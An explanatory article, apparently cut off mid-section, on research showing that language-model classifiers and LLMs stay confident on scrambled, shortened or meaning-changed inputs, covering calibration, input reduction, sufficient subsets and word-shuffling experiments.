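# When language models predict confidently without regard to meaning

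## Confidence, meaning and the tests that separate them

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text. Developers use them to sort sentences into categories, answer questions about documents and, in chatbots, hold conversations. The model assigns a probability to the answer it chooses, and people read this probability as the model's confidence. Since the late 2010s, researchers have repeatedly found that it can stay high even after the text is changed so that it no longer makes sense or means something else.

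Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, give a typical case. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. For a pair of sentences about the need to make distinctions when looking back on history, it predicted "entailment" (the second follows from the first) with probability 0.99. They then sorted the words of the second sentence alphabetically, so that it began "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking". The model still predicted "entailment", with probability 0.97.

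Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether behaviour like this shows a lack of understanding, partly because they disagree about what understanding a text requires. Readers can follow the experiments without settling that question, and it is easier to consider once they know the results.

### How a classifier arrives at 0.99

The model in this example is a fine-tuned classifier. Its makers start from a model pretrained on general text, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and train it further on labelled examples of a single task. From then on it can output only that task's labels, here entailment, neutral and contradiction. For every input it computes one raw score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

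pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the scores are 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounding pushes the total slightly over one).

The probabilities always sum to one over the allowed labels, so none can go to "this is not a sentence" unless the designers have provided a label for it. "Neutral" is not a substitute, because it describes a sentence whose truth the premise leaves open, and as Gupta and colleagues point out, a scrambled hypothesis is not a sentence. The most a three-label classifier can do to signal a problem is spread its probability evenly, about 0.33 per label, and they argue that a reliable model would do roughly that.

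Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 produce exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If a senseless input lowered all three scores by the same amount, the confidence would not change.

A large language model (LLM), the kind behind today's chatbots, gets its task from a written prompt and needs no separate training for it. It predicts the next word or piece of a word using a softmax over a whole vocabulary, which includes the words to object to a senseless input. Experimenters often remove that option to get comparable numbers. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compared fine-tuned classifiers with eight LLMs. Its prompts asked for one word out of entailment, neutral and contradiction, and for the openly released models it counted whichever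 of those words had the highest probability. Under that rule, an LLM cannot object any more than RoBERTa could. When a chatbot replies freely, its users usually see no probability, so "confidence" has to mean how sure the wording sounds.

### Calibration and temperature

A confidence figure is useful to the extent that it matches how often the model is right. This match is known as calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each made at confidence 0.8: if the model is well calibrated, 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence:

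P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

No finite set of predictions can settle that for every possible p. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore groups predictions into bins of similar confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and it then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

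ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 85% of them right, then makes 40 with an average confidence of 0.70 and gets 65% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

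Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of roughly 4 to 10% in most of the image and text classifiers they tested, usually from overconfidence. They suggest this happens because a large network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can still improve its training score by pushing the probabilities of those answers closer to one. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a single number T before softmax. With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities soften to about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Engineers pick the T that best fits labelled examples held back from training. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one film-review classifier from 6.63% to 1.84%.

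Dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot change their order, so the chosen label stays the same and accuracy does too. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. (The "temperature" setting on an LLM is the same formula, which users adjust by hand to make the output more or less random.)

Temperature scaling is seriously limited on nonsense because it applies the same temperature to every input, sensible or not. If the two losing labels share the remainder equally, a temperature of 2 lowers the 0.99 in the opening example to about 0.88 and the 0.97 to about 0.80. The scrambled sentence still gets the same label with high confidence. When Gupta and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their classifier, its ECE fell from 0.11 to 0.09, but it kept its old labels on senseless inputs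 about as often as before.

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, and accuracy requires a right answer. A scrambled sentence has none, so a prediction about it can't be scored as correct or incorrect. A classifier could therefore be perfectly calibrated on ordinary text and still return 0.97 for word salad. Even where right answers exist, good calibration on familiar material is a weak guarantee for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data became less like the training set.

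According to 2025 research that Mattei and Loureiro summarise, LLMs are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, both in predicting the next word and in answering questions. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs, can worsen this calibration, and so can having the model reason step by step before it answers.

### The tasks and the datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the best-known NLI dataset, MNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs. The premises come from existing texts in ten kinds of English, including telephone calls and travel guides. Paid workers wrote three hypotheses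 for each premise: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect.

Annotators don't always agree on the labels. In one pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. The official label is neutral, though one of the four people who checked the pair chose entailment. Across the corpus, individual labels matched the majority label 88.7% of the time. People who write sentences to order also develop habits, such as putting a "not" in the false one, and a classifier can learn to detect the habit instead of making the inference. Researchers call such a surface feature a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right label in a dataset without the reasoning the task was supposed to test.

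Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, tried to make shortcuts harder to use. To build their dataset, ANLI, they gave each worker a premise and a target label, and the worker wrote hypotheses until a live model got one wrong or the permitted tries ran out. Other people then checked the worker's label. The researchers collected the data in three rounds, each with a stronger model. A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, ANLI and two other datasets scored about 91% on MNLI and 53.7% on ANLI, where guessing gives 33%. The gap has since shrunk. In the comparison by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, Qwen3.8-27B, an openly released LLM given only a prompt, scored 88.9% on MNLI and 75.2% on ANLI.

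MNLI is also part of *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine English tasks built from existing datasets to compare models across tasks. Two of the other tasks are often used in experiments with damaged text. In paraphrase detection, the model decides whether two texts mean the same, using sentences from the news (MRPC) or questions posted on Quora (QQP). In sentiment classification, it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2). Both tasks have only two labels, so a model with no useful evidence should give each label a probability near 0.5.

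In reading comprehension, the model receives a passage and a question. The standard dataset, SQuAD, contains 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. Because every question in the original version had an answer, a system only had to pick the phrase that looked most likely. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, each with a tempting wrong phrase nearby. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Systems for this second version, SQuAD 2.0, may abstain from answering. The best system in 2018 had an F1 score of 66.3, against 89.5 for people. F1 measures how much the words of the given answer overlap with those of the correct one.

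### Three kinds of edit

The experiments all alter an item's text and compare the model's answer and confidence before and after. How the model should respond depends on how the alteration affects the meaning.

An edit that preserves a question's meaning, such as replacing "Who is" with "Who's", does not change the right answer, so the model's answer should not change either. If it does, the model is too sensitive. This is the better-known fault, and much of the research on fooling language models consists of finding harmless rewordings that change the model's answer.

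A meaning-changing edit gives the item a different correct answer. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) tested a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0. One passage said that the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, the model answered "San Mateo" with a confidence of 0.98. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.99, although it had been trained with the option to abstain and should have done so. Having a "no answer" option therefore doesn't prevent this error by itself. The team had searched for substitutions that raised the model's confidence, so the example is weak evidence of how a model treats a random edit. But the search succeeded on more than half of the questions by swapping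 names alone, so such cases were not rare.

An edit that destroys meaning leaves no right answer, as when Gupta and colleagues sorted the words of the hypothesis alphabetically. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) use the term "rubbish examples", borrowed from image research, for inputs that a person would assign to no class but a model classifies with high confidence. A model should abstain on such inputs or, where the labels do not allow it, show low confidence.

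A model is meaning-insensitive if it keeps its answer and its confidence after an edit that changes or destroys the meaning of its input. This fault can be hard to distinguish from its opposite, too much sensitivity. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36. One system had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, but it switched to Jeff Dean after the addition of a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Jia and Liang attribute such errors to too little sensitivity, even though the changed answer looks like a sign of too much, because the systems treated a sentence that shared words with the question as if it answered the question. They suggest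 that such a system barely distinguishes Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 from Tadakatsu moving there in 1881.

Sorting edits into these kinds takes human judgement, because a program that swaps words may not change a question's meaning. Welbl and colleagues manually checked a sample of their successful substitutions and found that 84% of the name swaps produced a proper question with a different answer or none, compared with 51% of swaps of other words. Of the questions produced by those other swaps, 24% were incoherent and 15% still had the original answer, so the model was right to keep it.

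## Questions cut down to one or two words

In 2018, Feng and colleagues tested a method they called input reduction. They deleted words from a question one at a time, always choosing the word that mattered least to the model, and stopped just before the model's answer changed. This should leave the words the answer depends on. Many questions shrank to one or two words that were uninformative to a reader, and the models stayed about as confident as before.

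### Scoring the words and deleting them

The procedure needs a measure of how much each word matters. The most direct one is leave-one-out: delete a word, run the model again and see how far the probability of its original answer falls. For an input x and the answer y that the model first chose, the importance of the word xᵢ is

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

where f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y. If confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.60 when a word goes, that word scores 0.30. A score near zero means that the model barely reacts to the deletion, and a negative score means that it becomes more confident without the word. Researchers often display such word-importance scores as a heatmap, with the strongest colour on the highest-scoring words, and offer it as an explanation of the prediction.

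Leave-one-out takes a separate run of the model for every word. Feng and colleagues used a cheaper approximation. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and calculus gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Multiplying embedding and gradient entry by entry and adding up the products gives

g(xᵢ) ≈ eᵢ · ∂f(y | x) / ∂eᵢ

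where eᵢ is the embedding of xᵢ. This estimates how much confidence the model would lose if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the output changes in a straight line along the way. One pass forward through the network and one pass back yield the scores of all the words at once. In these experiments the approximation picked the same words for deletion as the full leave-one-out calculation.

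Input reduction then scores the remaining words, deletes the lowest-scoring one and checks whether the model's prediction has changed. If it hasn't, the method repeats these steps with new scores. If it has, the method restores the last deleted word and stops. Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can miss a shorter version that keeps the prediction, so the researchers added beam search, which follows several candidate deletions in parallel. They set the beam width to five and narrowed it as the text got shorter, down to one for inputs of four words or fewer.

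The experiments covered three tasks. For SQuAD, they shortened the question but not the paragraph, and the model had to keep choosing exactly the same phrase. For SNLI, an NLI dataset from 2015, they shortened only the hypothesis. For VQA, which consists of questions about photographs, they shortened the question. All three models used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads words in order.

### From the Broncos to "did practice Super?"

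One SQuAD paragraph describes how two American football teams prepared for a Super Bowl. The Panthers used the practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. Asked where the Broncos practised, the model correctly answered "Stanford University". It predicts the first and last word of an answer separately, so it has two confidences at each step of cutting down the question.

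| Word deleted | Question that remains | Confidence (first word, last word) |
|---|---|---|
| none | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
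| the | Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| Where | did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable because the remaining words could refer to either the Broncos or the Panthers. Yet "Broncos" had the lowest importance score of any word in the original question, and removing it barely changed the model's confidence. This may be because the paragraph uses "practiced" as a verb only for the Broncos, so a model that picks a place near that verb will answer Stanford even without the team name. Confidence stayed around 0.9 through four more deletions and fell only when "Where" was removed, though the answer was still "Stanford University".

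In another paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gave Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spent the money on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked what Tesla spent the money on, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to the word "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91.

In one published SNLI example, the premise described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis said that two men were dancing there. The model predicted "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.977. With the hypothesis cut to "dancing", it still predicted "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.706, even though the premise describes people dancing.

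On average, 2.27 words remained of a SQuAD question, 1.50 of an SNLI hypothesis and 2.30 of a VQA question. Confidence was slightly lower on the reduced inputs than on the originals for SQuAD and SNLI, and higher for VQA. The procedure favours inputs with high confidence, because it always deletes words whose removal lowers the model's confidence only a little or even raises it. Confidence could well be different on questions that lost the same number of words at random.

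### Testing the remnants on people

A reduced input that looks senseless might still contain enough information for a careful reader. To check, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, then had one group of online workers answer the original versions and another group answer the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw an original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one produced by input reduction and one by deleting words at random, and chose which of the two they preferred.

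| Task | Human accuracy, original (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) | Preferred input reduction to random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

People lost more than half their accuracy on SQuAD and on the entailment pairs, while the models' answers were by construction unchanged. The preferences were close to even except on VQA, so the words the model relied on mostly looked random to people. The other SNLI results are less clear-cut. Accuracy on neutral pairs barely fell, perhaps because "neutral" is the natural reply to a hypothesis that says almost nothing. On contradictions, people were still right 60.6% of the time, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Some of the shortened hypotheses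 probably kept real evidence. For example, "sleeping" alone would be a fair reason to suspect a conflict with a premise about people dancing.

The researchers gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs, fifty for each label, to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time. The two models, trained on the same data, had apparently learned similar associations between single words and labels. SNLI is known to contain such shortcuts, which also let a classifier do well without seeing the premise.

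### Overconfidence and unstable heatmaps

Feng and colleagues give two explanations, the first of which is overconfidence. Training rewards a model for putting high probability on the right answers to complete questions, but not for having low confidence when a question is missing its subject. Stopping training sooner would not have helped, even though a network's confidence keeps rising after its accuracy levels off. When the researchers ran input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved after every round of training, the early versions gave similar results.

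Their second explanation concerns the importance scores. Deleting an unimportant word should leave the other scores roughly the same, but it can change them completely. One question asked which company won free advertisement due to a QuickBooks contest. After "contest" was deleted, "advertisement" was the most important word left. "QuickBooks" was then the least important, but deleting it made "advertisement" the least important, so "advertisement" was deleted next. The prediction had not changed. The authors call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that a small edit that hardly affects the output can greatly affect how the output depends on the remaining words.

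This limits what a heatmap can explain. Most networks combine words in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, so a word's score holds only while all the other words are in place. Readers can miss this if they take the colours to show a fixed amount that each word adds to the prediction. Leave-one-out can also miss redundant words. If either of two words is enough for the answer, deleting just one changes nothing, so both get a score near zero.

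A heatmap can also be accurate and still hide the fault. In the Broncos question, it would have left "Broncos" uncoloured, correctly showing that the model was ignoring the name. But the heatmap of a complete question often highlights sensible words, and only repeated deletion reveals that the model doesn't need them. Single-word scores also remain fragile in LLMs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared deletion scores between models and found a median agreement of 0.168 for single words and 0.451 for whole sentences.

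### Training a model to be unsure

If models are confident on remnants because nobody trained them otherwise, more training might cure them. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on every training example, collected the remnants and continued training with a new objective, which the model should make as large as possible:

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum runs over ordinary examples x and rewards probability on the correct answer y. The second runs over the remnants x̃ and rewards entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. With three labels, the probabilities 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02 have an entropy of about 0.27, while an even split has the maximum, about 1.10. λ weights the second sum relative to the first, and the researchers kept it small, at 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

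With this entropy regularisation, accuracy on ordinary examples rose from 77.41% to 78.03% on SQuAD and changed by less than 0.1 points on the other two tasks. Input reduction stopped earlier on the new models. The average number of words left rose from 2.27 to 4.97 on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52 instead of 0.91.

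People also did better on the new remnants, though still much worse than on complete inputs. Their score on SQuAD rose from 31.72 to 51.61, recovering about two fifths of the drop caused by the original reduction. On VQA it rose from 40.60% to 51.85%, recovering about a third. On SNLI, where the hypotheses averaged 2.2 words and were still seldom sentences, scores rose slightly for entailment (27.66% to 32.37%) and contradiction (60.60% to 63.90%) and fell for neutral (52.66% to 50.50%).

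The remedy worked only when the researchers trained models on the particular fragments on which they were overconfident. For comparison, they also trained models on inputs with the same number of words removed at random, which neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced inputs longer.

### Small sufficient subsets in reviews and photographs

A short remnant is not always a sign of a fault. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, looked for what they call sufficient input subsets. Such a subset S is a smallest possible set of words or pixels that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold τ when everything else is hidden:

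f(x_S) ≥ τ

Their search resembles input reduction, but it hides a word by replacing it with an average value, so the text keeps its length. It also continues until it has hidden every word, then restores words in reverse order until the output reaches τ. Confidence can dip and recover as words are hidden, so a search that stopped at the first dip would miss smaller subsets. Once it finds a subset, the search hides it and looks for another among the remaining words, stopping when those words no longer support the decision.

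They applied this to two networks that use the text of a beer review to predict how highly the reviewer rated the aroma. Many of the subsets made good sense, such as "grapefruit, mango, pineapple" or "smell, amazing, wonderful". A few words can be enough to predict the rating in this task, so a model that needs only three is not ignoring meaning. The subsets also exposed a weakness in one network, which often relied on general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice" that could just as well be about the taste. Subsets sufficient for one network usually weren't for the other, although the two performed about equally well. One review contained three separate sufficient subsets. Deleting any single word leaves at least two of them intact, so leave-one-out could easily score every word as unimportant.

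The same method gave results much closer to the one-word question "did" when applied to photographs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as ships and birds. They kept the 5% of pixels that best supported each prediction and blacked out the rest. One network correctly classified 92.5% of both the complete pictures and the remnants, with slightly higher confidence on the remnants. Four people who tried to classify a sample of the remnants got 19.2% right. Carter, Jain and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a model finds strong evidence for a category in a pattern that means nothing to a person. In larger photographs from ImageNet, the pixels sufficient for the prediction often lay outside the object. For a picture of a pizza, they were mostly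 on the edge of the plate and the table.

Carter and colleagues point out that Feng's team had not asked whether the senseless patterns were genuine regularities of the dataset. Carter's team checked this for images by training new networks on only the 5% remnants. These networks classified the remnants of new pictures with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for networks trained and tested on random selections of 5%. They conclude that the patterns are valid statistical signals, which a model can use to score well on the benchmark without recognising the objects.

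That conclusion may be too strong. The original network had processed each whole picture and kept the pixels that favoured its own prediction, so a new network could learn to infer that prediction from which pixels were kept. The near-identical accuracies of the two networks fit both explanations equally well.

### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

The check matters because the main objection to all deletion tests is that they use out-of-distribution inputs. Hardly any training question reads "did" or "Where did practice Super?", so a model's output on such inputs may reflect accidents of how it was built and reveal little about why it gave the same answer to the complete question.

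Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while networks trained from scratch on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, and the first network failed because it had never learned to use damaged photographs. The team therefore proposed to test importance scores by removing the supposedly important pixels from the whole dataset, training a new network and measuring the loss in accuracy.

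Retraining has drawbacks too. It produces a different network from the one whose predictions need explaining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Its scores can also be misleading. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred importance maps with a standard filter, which cannot add information about the network, and the blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring groups the removed pixels into compact blocks, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels, whether or not the network relied on them.

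The photographs show a model failing on damaged inputs, whereas Feng's models kept their answers. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make an argument that applies to both cases. They grant that if a particular model's confidence changes after a deletion, the deletion caused the change. But people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on things like the random numbers used to start training. Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Hiding the word leaves only a placeholder that the model never saw in training, so every importance score is based on a comparison with an essentially arbitrary number.

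They made cut inputs familiar to the model by adding to each batch of training examples a copy in which only 5 to 50% of the words remained, with the original label. This lowered accuracy on complete inputs by 0.7 points on average. They then searched for the subsets of words that best preserved the model's confidence. On SNLI, an ordinary BERT model's confidence was 1.65 points higher on the best subsets than on the full text, while confidence for the model trained on cut inputs was 14.16 points lower. So on SNLI, a good part of the reason tiny sufficient subsets are easy to find is that cut inputs are unfamiliar to ordinary models.

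It accounts for much less on the other datasets that Hase and colleagues tested. On four tasks that pair a question or claim with a longer document, the best subsets raised confidence whether or not the model had trained on cut inputs. Those tests removed words only from the document, so the result is better evidence about redundancy in documents than about questions cut down to a word like "did".

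Hase and colleagues used the extra training to teach their model to guess the original label from whatever words were left, while Feng and colleagues trained theirs to spread its probability evenly. Which is better depends on how the confidence will be used. Someone studying what a prediction is based on may want the best guess from partial evidence, but someone who relies on the answer needs a warning that the question is incomplete.

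The objection is strongest against the claim that the words left in a shortened question show what the original answer was based on. The model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" when given only "did", but it may still have used the other words when given the full question. The objection is much weaker against the finding about confidence, because a useful confidence figure should fall when the input is unfamiliar. People do send incomplete questions by accident, and "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is not very unusual. It lacks only one word, and the model was as confident in its answer as before.

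According to *ICE* (2026), the way an experimenter removes words still affects whether importance scores appear to match an LLM's behaviour. Filling the gaps with other natural text makes the input less unusual, but the new words can bring back some of the evidence the deletion was meant to remove.

### Shortened prompts for large language models

LLMs can also perform well with much of their input removed, but it matters a lot which part is removed. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, deleted words from the worked example that precedes the real question in a prompt. Importance scores didn't reliably show which words could be removed, so they tried deletions and kept those that improved accuracy. The remaining text often looked like gibberish, but with about half of the example prompt deleted, the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on six classification tasks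 rose from 69.6% to 77.5%.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, came closer to the original procedure because they required the output to stay the same. Their prompts contained examples of how to translate programming requests into logical formulas. Using a method from software engineering, they deleted ever smaller chunks of the examples and kept a deletion only if it didn't change the result. Across six models, an average of 65.3% of the characters in the examples could be deleted without changing the formulas for two test requests. The labels and logical expressions had to stay, but most of the prose could be removed. The study tested only two requests, but the text that remained made sense for the task.

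In both experiments the final question stayed complete and still had a right answer. A good model should keep that answer, and the results mainly show that the examples contained more text than the model needed. The same is true of *Short-Context Dominance* (2025), which defines the shortest stretch of preceding text from which an LLM still predicts the next word correctly and with a set margin of confidence.

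*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on shortened questions about school mathematics, science and general knowledge. A program first removed small words such as "the" and "of", then everything except nouns, verbs and numbers, then the verbs too, and finally everything after the fifteenth remaining word. Accuracy fell as the program removed more words, in the worst cases to below 10%. Replies also tended to get longer at first. With only the small words removed, GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) per question and wrote 18 more.

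So unlike the 2018 classifiers, these models did not keep giving the right answer. The comparison is uneven, however, because Adeyemi and colleagues deleted words by grammatical type, whereas input reduction searches for words it can remove without changing a particular model's answer. As they shortened the questions, they also lowered the maximum reply length, from 400 tokens to 20 at the strictest level, which may have caused some of the errors there. The errors also don't show that the models were uncertain, since a model can sound certain when it is wrong.

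A model that gives the same answer after the question is removed may still have good reasons for it. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) removed the questions from multiple-choice tests and asked twelve LLMs to choose among the options using any strategy. All of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on a test of school science, where guessing would give about 25%. The researchers then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of it used superficial cues, such as picking the odd one out. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model tried to reconstruct a question from the science test, its version matched the meaning of the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose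 a wrong one.

The models' written reasoning passed several checks of whether it reflected their choices, but Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence, and they could not rule out that the models had seen the tests in training. Still, their results weaken the assumption that a model that answers without seeing the question must be using a shortcut. A person who had to guess the question about Tesla from the word "did" might also choose the Colorado Springs experiments, since they are what he did with the money. That guess would be reasonable, but it would not justify a confidence of 0.91, especially when the model's confidence on the complete question was only 0.78.

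## Shuffled sentences that keep their labels

Unlike input reduction, which removes most of a question's words, shuffling keeps every word and changes only the order. Word order carries much of the meaning in English, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things even though they contain the same words. In 2020 and 2021, three research teams shuffled sentences from standard datasets and gave them to fine-tuned classifiers. The classifiers gave most of the shuffled sentences the same labels as the originals, with almost as much confidence.

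### Nine ways to destroy a sentence

The alphabetically sorted sentence about looking back on history comes from a larger experiment by Gupta and colleagues. They define a destructive transformation as a function that turns an input into one with no correct label.

They built nine such transformations, four of which rely on reordering. Sort puts the words of a sentence in alphabetical order, Reverse reverses the word order, and Shuffle reorders the words at random until no two originally adjacent words are still adjacent. CopySort replaces the second text of a pair with an alphabetical list of the first text's words.

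Another four use gradient-based importance scores like those in input reduction. Drop, for example, deletes the lower-scoring half of the words, and CopyOne replaces the second text with the single most important word of the first. The last transformation, PBSMT, is named after phrase-based statistical machine translation, an older translation method. The researchers trained a separate program for each label to "translate" premises into hypotheses. One program, for example, was trained only on contradicting pairs. The output reuses phrases typical of the label but is mostly ungrammatical.

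In one MNLI pair, the premise is that steps make a building unsuitable for people with heart problems, and the hypothesis is that the interior suits them well. PBSMT replaced the hypothesis with "there was no way to the is unsuitable for the park and infirm". RoBERTa still predicted "contradiction", and its confidence rose from 0.994 to 0.997. In a pair of Quora questions, CopyOne reduced "How can I ask my question on Quora?" to "ora". The model still predicted that the two questions meant the same, with 0.9998 confidence.

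To check whether the transformations destroy meaning, the team showed online workers 100 examples of each, mixed with unaltered sentences. Three workers judged each sentence, and the majority judgment was final.

| Transformation | Judged meaningless by people (%) | Label kept on MNLI (%) | Average confidence on MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.8 | – | 98.27 |
| Sort | 94.1 | 79.1 | 94.86 |
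| Reverse | 95.6 | 76.9 | 94.15 |
| Shuffle | 94.2 | 79.4 | 94.94 |
| CopySort | 95.4 | 90.5 | 97.96 |
| Drop | 85.8 | 69.4 | 94.01 |
| PBSMT | 79.9 | 57.0 | 95.05 |

A model choosing at random among the three labels would match its earlier answer 33.3% of the time. Gupta and colleagues report an average of 82.4% for the four reorderings, though the individual figures average 81.5%. CopySort inflates both averages. It discards the original hypothesis, so the researchers counted how often the model predicted "entailment", the label that heavy word overlap tends to trigger. The other three reorderings average 78.5%. Across all nine transformations, the model's average confidence on MNLI was 94.6%, less than four percentage points below its confidence on intact pairs.

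The model was right on 87.3% of intact pairs and kept 79.4% of its labels under Shuffle, so it must have given at least two thirds of the shuffled pairs the correct label for the original. People did much worse on damaged text. Gupta and colleagues asked workers to label 450 damaged pairs, reconstructing the text as best they could, and the workers got 35% right, compared with 77% on intact pairs. On film reviews, which have only two labels, they got 49% right, compared with 83% on intact reviews. The human figures cover all nine transformations, some harsher than shuffling, so they aren't directly comparable with the model's figure for Shuffle, but the gap is too wide for the harsher transformations to explain it.

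Larger models did no better. Averaged over the transformations, the base version of RoBERTa kept 71.7% of its labels and the large version kept 73.5%. Two LSTM-based models kept 73.5% and 75.8%, even though LSTMs read words in order.

### Better calibration, same answers

High confidence on nonsense looks like a calibration problem, so the team tried three standard ways of improving calibration: temperature scaling, label smoothing and focal loss. Label smoothing softens the training target. With three labels and a smoothing value of 0.1, the target probabilities are 0.933 for the right label and 0.033 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. Focal loss multiplies the usual training penalty by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the right label and γ is a positive number. At p = 0.99 the penalty is almost zero, so raising p further reduces it very little.

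| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (ECE) | Label kept after reordering (%) | Label kept after PBSMT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.31 | 0.11 | 82.35 | 57.02 |
| label smoothing | 86.89 | 0.06 | 81.85 | 56.30 |
| focal loss | 86.98 | 0.05 | 80.39 | 56.49 |
| temperature scaling | 87.31 | 0.09 | 81.49 | 57.04 |

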